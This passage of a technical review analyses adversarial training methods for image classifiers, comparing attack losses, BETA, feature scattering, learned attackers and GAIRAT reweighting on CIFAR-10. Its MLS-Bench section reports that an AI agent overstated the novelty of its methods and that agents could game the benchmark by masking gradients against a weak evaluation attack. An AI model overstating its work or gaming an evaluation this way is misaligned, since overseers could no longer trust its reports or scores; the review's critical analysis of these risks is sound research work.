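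The ResNet-18 gains also start from a low baseline. Pang and colleagues' plain PGD-AT model was more robust than either RPAT or RAAT on the same architecture, even though RAAT's training settings largely follow theirs. With a different setting for the network's normalization layers during the attack, they reached 48.75% under AutoAttack at a clean accuracy of 83.48%. The gains over ReBAT are more convincing because that baseline is stronger, but they are only 0.28 points for RPAT and 0.93 for RAAT.

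## What loss should the attack maximize?

The attacker wants the model to mislabel the image, but PGD can't maximize the error count directly because it has no useful gradient. A prediction is either right or wrong, and that doesn't change until the image crosses the decision boundary. PGD therefore maximizes a substitute loss that changes smoothly with the image. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the same loss that the weight update minimizes.

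The attack can maximize a different loss from the one training minimizes. It can raise the logit margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score), the divergence from the clean prediction (as in TRADES), or a quantity that ignores the label.

### How cross-entropy weighs the wrong classes

The probabilities of the wrong classes, or rivals, add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Dividing each rival's probability by this total gives weights that add up to 1:

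$$q_i=\frac{p_i}{1-p_y}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy gradient given earlier can then be written as

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{i\neq y}q_i\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\Big)$$

The bracket contains a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. The factor in front is positive and affects only the gradient's length. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so this factor makes no difference unless p_y is so close to 1 that rounding turns the gradient into zero.

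The gradient of cross-entropy is a positive multiple of the gradient of the soft margin, which is the logarithm of Σe^{z_j} over the wrong classes, minus z_y. The two losses therefore give the same PGD step. Ding and colleagues proved this relationship and used it to justify cross-entropy in MMA training. The hard margin uses only the highest-scoring wrong class. With ten classes, the soft margin exceeds the hard margin by at most ln 9, or about 2.2, but PGD can still move a pixel in opposite directions under the two losses.

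Suppose the correct class is "bird" and the main rivals are "deer" and "frog". Brightening a certain pixel raises the deer score at a rate of 1, lowers the frog score at a rate of 2 and leaves the bird score unchanged.

| Deer logit | Frog logit | Deer weight | Frog weight | Slope of soft margin | Slope of hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.35 | +1 |
| 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | +0.88 | +1 |

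When the rivals are nearly level, cross-entropy darkens the pixel because frog has the steeper slope, while the hard margin brightens it to help deer. Once deer is well ahead, both brighten it. (Multiplying the logits by a moderate constant also shifts the weight towards the top rival, which matters for testing reweighted models.)

Maximizing cross-entropy can push the image towards several wrong classes at once without reaching any of them. The hard margin includes only the wrong class with the highest score, so its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest. Ding and colleagues found margin gradients unstable in practice, so they trained with cross-entropy.

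### Margin losses as test attacks

Margin losses tend to work better than cross-entropy for testing trained CIFAR-10 models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared four losses on the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. The table averages the paper's results for 100-step APGD attacks, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

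| Attack loss | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.40% |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | 68.54% |
| Hard logit margin | 68.39% |
| Probability margin | 68.16% |

The probability margin, which Xie and colleagues proposed, is the probability of the most probable wrong class minus the correct class's probability, p_y. Its gradient combines a push away from the correct class, weighted by p_y, with a push towards the most probable wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. It was the strongest of the four losses on all 29 models in the study. The hard margin was less consistent, and on ImageNet it was weaker than cross-entropy on six of eleven models.

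A loss that finds more errors in a finished model isn't necessarily better for adversarial training, because during training the model adapts to whatever attack is used.

### Three attack losses in PGD-AT and TRADES

The most direct evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues, who in 2020 combined three attack losses with the weight updates of PGD-AT and TRADES. They used the same network and training budget as in their step-count experiment. The weaker test below is PGD-40 with the margin loss, and the stronger one is their usual combination of AutoAttack components and MultiTargeted.

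| Weight update | Attack loss | Clean | Clean, extra images | Weaker test | Weaker test, extra images | Stronger test | Stronger test, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT | Divergence | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| PGD-AT | Margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
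| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | Divergence | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

Under the weaker test, the margin attack gave the best result for PGD-AT, 0.85 points above cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 alone. Under the stronger test, it was 2.01 points behind cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 alone and 3.23 points behind with extra images. The stronger test lowered the accuracy of the margin-trained networks by about six points, compared with three for those trained with cross-entropy.

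Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. Any model loses some accuracy under a stronger test, but a drop twice the baseline's suggests that the weaker test was missing errors. The weaker test also maximized the same loss as the training attack. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the network learned to make gradient steps towards the highest-scoring wrong class ineffective while errors towards other classes remained. MultiTargeted would find those errors because it targets each class in turn.

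Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD-40 may have added to the problem, because it could favour the epochs with the most masking.

With TRADES, the margin attack caused less masking (drops of 3.19 and 3.55 points) but still gave the lowest robust accuracy of the three losses. Cross-entropy beat the usual divergence attack by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 alone and trailed it by 0.47 points with extra images, though the 0.47-point difference may be noise.

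With PGD-AT, by contrast, the divergence attack raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points, with no extra sign of masking, as one would expect from a weaker attack. The attack may be weaker because it ignores the label. If the model mistakes a clean image of a bird for a deer, the attack moves the prediction away from "deer", perhaps back towards "bird". This may be less of a problem in TRADES because its loss also includes the clean image with its correct label. With the same divergence attack, changing the weight update from PGD-AT to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.53% to 51.91%.

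### The case for separate objectives

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy is the right loss for the weight update but not for the attack. The trainer needs an upper bound on the number of errors, as in FAT's theorem, but a high value of that bound doesn't guarantee the attacker an error. They therefore give the attacker and the trainer different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum because one side's gain is no longer always the other's loss.

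Their first example involves two possible outcomes of an attack. With ten classes, it could look like this:

- **Outcome A.** The correct class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The model is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21.
- **Outcome B.** The correct class has a probability of 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

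An attack on cross-entropy would choose outcome A and miss the error. An attack on the margin would choose outcome B.

Such a conflict can arise only within a limited range of losses. If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, the model is right. With ten classes, if the correct class has a probability below 1/10, another class must have a higher one, so the model is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is therefore ambiguous only between 0.69 and 2.30. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but for cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow without limit.

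Their second example is a complete classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean input, (0, −1), belongs to class 1, and the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 0.8.

| What the attack maximizes | Altered input | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Cross-entropy | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1, correct |
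| Margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

Classes 2 and 3 pull x₁ in opposite directions with equal weight, so their effects cancel. The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the score of class 1 and narrowly fails to cause an error.

This example depends on the Euclidean limit, under which changing one input more leaves less room to change the other. Under the ℓ∞ limit usual on CIFAR-10, each input could change by up to 0.8 regardless of the other. The highest cross-entropy would be at a corner such as (0.8, −0.2), where class 3 beats class 1 by 0.8 to 0.2. PGD would still need a random start to reach it, because the slope for x₁ is exactly zero at the clean input.

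Robey and colleagues also overstate the case when they claim that using cross-entropy for the attack "voids all guarantees" of robustness. If the model misclassifies any point in the permitted region, the cross-entropy there is at least 0.69, so the maximum over the region is too. Training that brings the true maximum below 0.69 therefore rules out every error in the region. Their approach bounds the error more tightly, but, as with FAT, that doesn't necessarily make it a better training target.

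### BETA: one attack for each wrong class

The algorithm that Robey and colleagues derive from this argument is called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. Each training iteration does the following:

1. For every wrong class j, start from a random perturbation of the image.
2. Take T steps that raise z_j − z_y, projecting the result back into the budget after each step.
3. Compare the final perturbations and keep the one with the largest margin.
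4. Update the weights with cross-entropy on that altered image.

Each BETA run targets a single class, so its gradient doesn't change abruptly when a different wrong class gets the highest score. If every run found its global maximum, BETA would find an error whenever one existed. But like PGD, it can stop at a local maximum.

BETA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With ten classes and ten steps, it takes 90 passes to attack an image, compared with 10 for PGD. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would take 9,990.

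BETA works very well as a test of robustness. With 30 steps, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast on average. The evidence for using it in training is weaker. The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each robust accuracy is the lowest under five attacks: FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-40, BETA with ten steps, and APGD. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on validation images.

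| Training attack | Attack passes per image | Clean, best checkpoint | Lowest robust, best checkpoint | Clean, last checkpoint | Lowest robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 83.21% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 81.42% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 77.20% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 86.67% | 41.02% |
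| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 85.30% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 81.72% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA beat PGD by 1.66 points in clean accuracy and 0.68 points in robust accuracy. By the end of training, its lead in robust accuracy had grown to 4.67 points. The PGD-trained network became less robust on test images after the first cut in the learning rate, a pattern known as robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained networks hardly changed.

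Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong attack loss. But BETA also used nine times as much computation per attack as PGD, and they did not run PGD with the same amount. Keeping the best PGD checkpoint recovers most of the difference with much less computation.

They don't report AutoAttack results for the BETA-trained networks, and the PGD baseline is weak. A ResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD-AT scored 46.74% under AutoAttack in Wang and Liu's experiments and 48.51% in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Both figures are higher than the 45.27% for 20-step BETA, even though AutoAttack is a harder test.

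### Why the margin results differ

Training with margin attacks seemed to help in Robey and colleagues' experiments but clearly hurt in those of Gowal and colleagues. The most important difference is probably how the attacks treat the rival classes. Gowal and colleagues ran one attack per image, which followed whichever rival was ahead at each step. Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, gives each rival a separate run and chooses among them only at the end, so a network can't defeat it just by making the top rival hard to reach.

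The accuracy figures partly fit this explanation. For 10-step BETA, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.9 points below the PGD-40 result, so there is little sign of masking. For 20-step BETA, the gap was 3.9 points, larger than the 2.3 points for PGD training.

BETA's extra computation could also explain its advantage. A fair comparison would give a cross-entropy attack the same 90 passes, either as nine restarts or as one long run, and test both networks with AutoAttack. Without that comparison, BETA's results support searching each wrong class separately more strongly than they support replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss.

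Margin losses also appear in one-step training, where a single gradient determines the whole perturbation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) combines a margin attack with a curvature penalty much like that of Qin and colleagues. A second version of the method, called SEAT, also keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. A small residual network trained with SEAT reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, compared with 49.0% for ten-step TRADES. Under AutoAttack, TRADES was ahead, with 46.4% to SEAT's 45.8%. SEAT is still a good use of computation, since it trained in about 45 minutes, compared with 22 hours for TRADES.

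The same comparison includes guided adversarial training, which combines the margin loss with a term that rewards predictions far from the clean one. Its one-step version reached 43.4% under PGD-50 and 39.0% under AutoAttack. One-step training with a random start and no guidance did better, with 45.1% and 41.5%. These methods differ in several other ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of the margin loss.

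### Attacking a whole batch without labels

An attack that uses the label can leak it into the perturbation, as happened with FGSM training. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid this by leaving the label out of the attack. They also argued that attacking each image separately ignores the relationships between images. Their method, feature scattering, perturbs a whole batch at once to move its logit vectors, as a set, as far as possible from those of the clean batch.

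The distance between the two sets comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points with another:

$$D=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left(1-\frac{z(x_i)^{\top}z(x'_j)}{\|z(x_i)\|\,\|z(x'_j)\|}\right)$$

Here z(x_i) is the logit vector of clean image i, and z(x′_j) is that of altered image j. The expression in brackets is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. T_ij is the share of clean image i matched with altered image j. In a batch of n images, each row and each column of T sums to 1/n.

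Training starts from a random perturbation of each image, computes the matching, and takes one signed step of size ε that increases D. The weight update then uses cross-entropy with the original labels, softened so that about half of each label's probability moves away from the correct class.

This objective can be zero even when the attack succeeds completely. Suppose a batch contains one bird and one deer, and the attack gives each image the other's logits. The model now gets both wrong, but D is zero because the altered bird is matched with the clean deer and the altered deer with the clean bird.

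Zhang and Wang reported that a WRN-28-10 trained with their method had a robust accuracy of 70.5% under PGD-20, compared with 44.9% for PGD-AT. When Croce and Hein tested the method in 2020, it no longer had an advantage over PGD-AT.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, original paper | 70.5% | 44.9% |
| C&W with 100 steps, original paper | 60.6% | 45.4% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 64.42% | 44.75% |
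| Square Attack, no gradients | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| APGD on DLR, untargeted | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| APGD on DLR, nine target classes | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| Full AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

A lead of more than 25 points became a deficit of 7.4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found more errors than APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which strongly suggests masked gradients. For PGD-AT, APGD found more errors than Square Attack, as expected.

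Changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR lowered the accuracy of feature scattering by 15.5 points, and targeting one class at a time lowered it by another 11.7. This may be because heavily softened labels train the network to give all the wrong classes similar probabilities, so the cross-entropy gradient averages up to nine directions with nearly equal weight. An attack aimed at one class avoids this averaging.

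The original results contained warning signs. With 20 steps for each attack, the model's accuracy was eight points lower under C&W than under PGD, while PGD-AT's accuracy was slightly higher under C&W. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. Zhang and Wang also tested with attacks computed on other networks, but these were much weaker, leaving accuracy at about 80% or more.

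Zhang and Wang also trained a model with a label-based attack, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. It reached 56.0% under PGD-20, 11 points above their PGD-AT baseline, so much of the apparent gain came from the rest of the recipe. They credit most of the remaining improvement to feature scattering, particularly the optimal matching. Matching each image only with its own altered version gave 57.5%, compared with 70.5% for the full method. All these comparisons rely on tests that greatly overstated the full method's robustness, so they can't show whether the matching improved robustness or only hid more errors.

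Bilateral adversarial training, an earlier method by the same two researchers, aims its attack at a wrong class and also perturbs the labels. Croce and Hein tested two of its models, whose reported robust accuracies were 58.6% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced these to 29.35% and 26.93%, well below PGD-AT. Because the method changes the labels as well as the attack, these results don't show that the targeted attack caused the low accuracy.

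## Can the attack be learned instead of set by hand?

In the methods covered so far, a person, a schedule or a formula sets the attack. A training algorithm can also learn the attack by adjusting a second set of parameters as the classifier changes. Researchers have tried this in three ways: learning how each step changes the image, choosing PGD's settings for each image, and assembling the attack from a list of operations.

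### Choosing each step by line search

The case for learning the steps began with a small experiment on MNIST. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, trained a convolutional network with ten-step PGD, once with a fixed step size and once with a backtracking line search. At each step, the search tries a large α first and halves it until

$$L(x'+\alpha p)\ge L(x')+c\,\alpha\,p^{\top}p$$

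Here x′ is the current altered image, p is the gradient of the loss at x′, and c is 0.0001. Because c is so small, the search accepts almost any step that raises the loss. If α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 both overshoot a peak and lower the loss, but α = 0.1 raises it, the attack uses 0.1.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 with line search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 87.33% | 86.09% |
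| Line search | 88.71% | 88.00% |

The line search made the test attack stronger, and training with it produced a more robust network. But the line search condition, as written, moves the image along the raw gradient, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the steps may have changed in direction as well as size. The baseline was also weak. In the same paper's main MNIST experiment, which used a different network, PGD training reached 94.89% accuracy under PGD-10.

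Every step size that the search tries needs another pass through the network, and Xiong and Hsieh considered this too expensive for regular use.

### A learned optimizer

Their alternative is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one attack step to the next. For each pixel channel, it takes the gradient g and a memory h of ten numbers, and produces a step s:

$$s_t=\tanh(Vh_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=\tanh(Ug_t+Wh_t)$$

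The attack adds s to the channel and clips the result to the budget, as PGD does. V and U hold 10 numbers each and W holds 100, so the optimizer has only 120 parameters, which all pixel channels share. Each channel has its own memory, so two channels with the same gradient can move differently if their earlier gradients differed. (The memory starts at zero, so the first step, as written, doesn't move the image.)

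Recurrent networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to each formula. Xiong and Hsieh left the biases out because they would keep pushing the image away from a peak even after the gradient had fallen to zero.

Each training iteration has three parts:

1. Add faint Gaussian noise to the image, as TRADES does, and run ten steps of the learned optimizer.
2. Update the optimizer's parameters to raise a weighted sum of the losses after each step. The loss after step t has weight t, so the final loss counts most, but early progress counts too.
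3. Update the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the final image.

Training a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 this way took 268.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 122.2 for PGD-AT. With TRADES, the learned optimizer made each epoch take 2.3 times as long. Much of the extra time probably goes into the second part, which differentiates through all ten attack steps.

The table gives the lowest accuracy under five attacks: PGD-10, PGD-100, C&W and two learned attacks. Xiong and Hsieh trained each model five times and reported the worst result.

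| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PGD-AT | 81.11% | 40.75% |
| VGG-16 | PGD-AT, learned optimizer | 81.22% | 42.89% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES | 78.08% | 45.95% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES, learned optimizer | 80.76% | 47.23% |
| Wide residual | PGD-AT | 86.28% | 45.13% |
| Wide residual | PGD-AT, learned optimizer | 85.92% | 45.98% |
| Wide residual | TRADES | 85.89% | 52.68% |
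| Wide residual | TRADES, learned optimizer | 84.21% | 54.11% |

Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.1 points, but the tests did not include AutoAttack. The experiment also lacks a baseline with equal computation. Doubling the training time would allow PGD with more than twenty steps, and Gowal and colleagues gained about half a point just by increasing the steps from ten to sixteen.

### Choosing PGD's settings for each image

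*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept PGD's update rule and learned its settings. A second network, the strategy network, takes the clean image as input and assigns probabilities to budgets from 3/255 to 15/255, step sizes from 1/255 to 6/255 and step counts from 3 to 15. If the numerators and step counts are whole numbers, there are 1,014 combinations. Training draws one combination for each image and runs PGD with it.

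The strategy network learns from a reward with three terms. To compute two of them, the algorithm makes a trial update of the classifier on the attacked image and measures how well the updated classifier performs:

$$R=\ell_{\text{attack}}-2\,\ell_{\text{PGD}}-4\,\ell_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term is the current classifier's loss on the attacked image. The second is the updated classifier's loss under an ordinary PGD-10 attack with a budget of 8/255, and the third is its loss on the clean image. A milder attack can therefore earn a higher reward if it improves the classifier more, as in this invented example:

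| Attack | ℓ_attack | ℓ_PGD | ℓ_clean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Milder | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −2.6 |

The reward has no usable gradient with respect to a choice such as the number of steps. Jia and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. For a batch of N images, it changes the strategy network's weights φ in the direction

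$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(a_n\mid x_n)$$

where aₙ is the combination drawn for image xₙ. On average, this makes combinations with higher rewards more likely.

The overhead depends on how often the strategy network learns. On a ResNet-18, PGD-AT took 261 minutes. LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes with an update interval of 1 and 365 minutes with an interval of 40, which Jia and colleagues chose for their other experiments. (Their text describes the interval as the number of strategy updates per classifier update, but the times fit the reverse.)

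These are the CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-34-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.17% | 55.08% | 51.69% |
| PGD-AT with LAS | 86.23% | 56.49% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% | 56.10% | 53.40% |
| TRADES with LAS | 85.24% | 57.07% | 54.15% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 58.13% | 53.90% |
| AWP with LAS | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |

The gains under AutoAttack range from 0.75 to 1.89 points. Under PGD-20, LAS-AT leads the PGD-AT model in the table by 1.4 points. A comparison elsewhere in the paper shows a lead of almost ten points because it uses the old PGD-AT baseline of 45.8%.

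The strategy network also learned a curriculum without an explicit schedule. Early in training it spread its choices over all the budgets, and by the end it mostly picked a few large ones. The source of the gain is therefore uncertain, because the baselines trained at 8/255 throughout, and Gowal and colleagues had already gained about a point from a fixed budget of 9.6/255. Jia and colleagues report that LAS-AT beat a random search over the same ranges, which suggests that larger budgets aren't the whole explanation. A baseline with one larger, well-chosen budget would have tested this more directly.

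The two reward terms for the updated classifier added less than a percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with only the first term reached 49.06%, compared with 49.89% with all three.

### Assembling the attack from components

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, search over the operations that make up an attack. At each of K steps, their attacker picks one of seven operations:

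- a signed gradient step or a raw gradient step, each with or without momentum (a running average of earlier gradients);
- Gaussian or uniform noise;
- no change, which allows the attack to stop early.

Ten steps allow 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) sequences. The attacker also sets each step's size as a weighted average of five values from 0.0002/255 to 2/255.

A2 uses attention to score each operation. The score is the dot product of two learned vectors, one computed from the current gradient and the other stored for that operation. A2 then draws an operation at random, with higher-scoring operations more likely to be drawn.

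A random draw would normally block the gradient the attacker needs to learn. A2 avoids this with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise κ to the scores e and computes softmax((e + κ)/τ). When the temperature τ is small, nearly all the weight falls on one operation, as in a real draw, but the result still changes smoothly with the scores. After each classifier update, A2 adjusts the attacker's parameters once to raise the classifier's loss.

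The attacker has 7.9 million parameters but adds little computation, because the passes through the classifier still take most of it. AWP training of a WRN-34-10 took 970 seconds per epoch with A2 and 920 without it.

Against four already trained models, ten steps of A2 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points more than PGD-10 did, making it about as strong as PGD-20. Xu and colleagues also used A2 to train a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and the table shows the results.

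| Base method | Clean, PGD | Clean, A2 | AutoAttack, PGD | AutoAttack, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30% | 84.54% | 47.04% | 48.36% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.54% | 53.08% | 55.03% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.53% | 51.10% | 52.38% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 87.54% | 54.04% | 54.86% |

These gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points are larger than expected from the attack's modest advantage over PGD-10. More varied perturbations and weak baselines may both have contributed. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, PGD-AT without A2 reached 51.69% on the same architecture, well above the 48.36% for PGD-AT with A2. On a smaller network, A2 raised PGD-AT's best accuracy under PGD-20 by only 0.17 points.

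AWP gives the fairest comparison between LAS-AT and A2, because the two papers' AWP baselines are almost identical. LAS-AT added 1.62 points under AutoAttack and A2 added 0.82, but LAS-AT could train on larger perturbations.

### When the attacker learns from the model it trains

All three attackers learn from the classifier they help to train, which adds to the usual risk of gradient masking. If the classifier's gradients lead away from harmful points, the attacker gets no signal to find them. Training can then settle on a weak attack and a classifier that withstands little besides that attack.

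The learned optimizer is the most vulnerable to gradient masking, because it uses the classifier's gradients both as input and as its training signal. Xiong and Hsieh checked trained models for masking by attacking them with perturbations computed on other networks. Their VGG-16 kept 63.17% accuracy against perturbations from a PGD-trained network, compared with 62.57% for PGD-AT. Direct attacks lowered the same model's accuracy to 42.89%, so the transferred perturbations are a mild test that can rule out severe masking but not partial masking.

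A2 depends on the same gradients, although its noise operations could move an image away from points where those gradients are misleading. Its training does not compare the attack with an outside standard. Xu and colleagues argue that the AutoAttack results rule out masking as the source of the gains. The results do support a real improvement over their own baselines, but for all four base methods, the accuracy gain was 0.4 to 1.6 points smaller under AutoAttack, the stronger test, than under PGD-20.

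LAS-AT has more protection against gradient masking. REINFORCE needs only the value of the reward, so masked gradients don't stop the strategy network from learning, and the PGD-10 term penalizes strategies that leave the classifier vulnerable to a standard attack. But PGD still follows the classifier's gradients, whatever settings it receives. If masked gradients make PGD-10 fail, the classifier also scores well on that term, so the reward could encourage masking. The AutoAttack gains suggest that this did not happen on a large scale.

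Jia and colleagues also prove that training converges, but the proof assumes that the reward has a single peak as a function of the strategy network's weights. This assumption is unrealistic for a ResNet-18, and it rules out that training could settle on a poor strategy.

Later work on a related setup also found that two networks are hard to balance when they train together. In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small guide network alongside the classifier. The classifier learned to match its predictions on attacked inputs to the guide's predictions on clean ones. It was most robust when the guide's clean accuracy stayed within a moderate range. The guide supplies targets instead of attacks, so this is only indirect evidence about learned attackers.

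### Adversarial trainers designed by AI systems

An AI agent can also write the whole training procedure. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 140 tasks in which agents try to invent machine-learning methods. The agent must improve robust accuracy while maintaining clean accuracy in four settings: a small network on MNIST, a PreAct ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The baselines are ordinary training, PGD-AT, TRADES, MART, and TRADES with AWP.

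In the main experiment, each agent saw the baselines' code and could take up to 20 actions, including three test runs, before choosing which result to submit. It could not search the web or change shared configuration such as the number of epochs. For each measure, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so success in one setting can't make up for failure in another.

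Adversarial training is one of eight tasks in the benchmark's area of trustworthy learning, which also covers attacks, privacy and poisoned data. These are the average scores for the whole area:

| System | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human baseline | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
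| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the human baselines and improved by 7.6 points between its first test and its final submission. Experts who reviewed submissions from across the benchmark found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines. They judged GPT-5.4's ideas the most structurally different, but said it tended to overstate their novelty.

A high score on the adversarial training task is good evidence of robustness only if the evaluation attack is strong enough to expose gradient masking. The benchmark's other safeguards stop an agent from enlarging the network or editing the test, but a trainer could mask gradients in all four settings without doing either. The three test runs add to the risk, because the agent can keep whichever design does best against the evaluation attack. Feature scattering, for instance, would have scored well on a PGD-20 test.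 A stronger test would be easy to add, since the task's software package already includes AutoAttack.

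## Should some training examples count for more than others?

The methods so far change what the attack does to an image. Instance reweighting changes how much each attacked image counts in the weight update. PGD-AT averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, so every image has a share of 1/128. Reweighting gives image i a weight ωᵢ and minimizes

$$\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_j \omega_j}\,L(\theta, x_i+\hat\delta_i, y_i)$$

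where δ̂ᵢ is the perturbation that the inner attack found.

### The argument behind GAIRAT

The best-known method of this kind is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT. Because a network may lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, as described earlier, GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, which do most to determine where the boundary lies. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compares this with support vector machines, an older type of classifier in which the points nearest the boundary largely determine its position.

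The paper also uses the idea to explain robust overfitting. During PGD-AT, the network learns to classify more and more of the attacked training images correctly, with a jump when the learning rate first falls. These images then dominate the average loss, so training mostly reinforces what the network has already learned and does little for the few images that remain vulnerable.

Cross-entropy already gives hard images more influence. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to that class, so the gradient for an attacked image with p_y = 0.2 is 16 times as large as for one with p_y = 0.95. GAIRAT argues that this is too little in adversarial training because of a "blocking effect", in which the network learns to prevent high-loss perturbations and the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter. It therefore measures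 importance separately from the loss.

### Counting steps to the boundary

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting attack steps. Before each of the K steps, the algorithm checks the model's label, and κ is the number of checks at which the label is still correct. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0. The weight is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

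where λ controls how many images get a high weight. A very large λ gives all images the same weight, as in PGD-AT. With K = 10 and λ = −1, the weights before normalization are:

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 |

Beyond κ = 4, an image's weight falls by a factor of about seven for each additional step it withstands. The next table applies these weights to an invented batch of 128 images, most of them far from the boundary.

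| κ | Number of images | Share of the loss weight, PGD-AT | Share of the loss weight, GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 78.1% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| 0 | 8 | 6.3% | 77.0% |

The 100 distant images have practically no effect on the update. A few images carry almost all the weight, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 13 images. If 127 images had κ = 10 and one had κ = 0, that one would get 99.9% of the weight. If all 128 had κ = 10, normalization would make their weights equal. An image's influence therefore depends heavily on which other images are in its batch.

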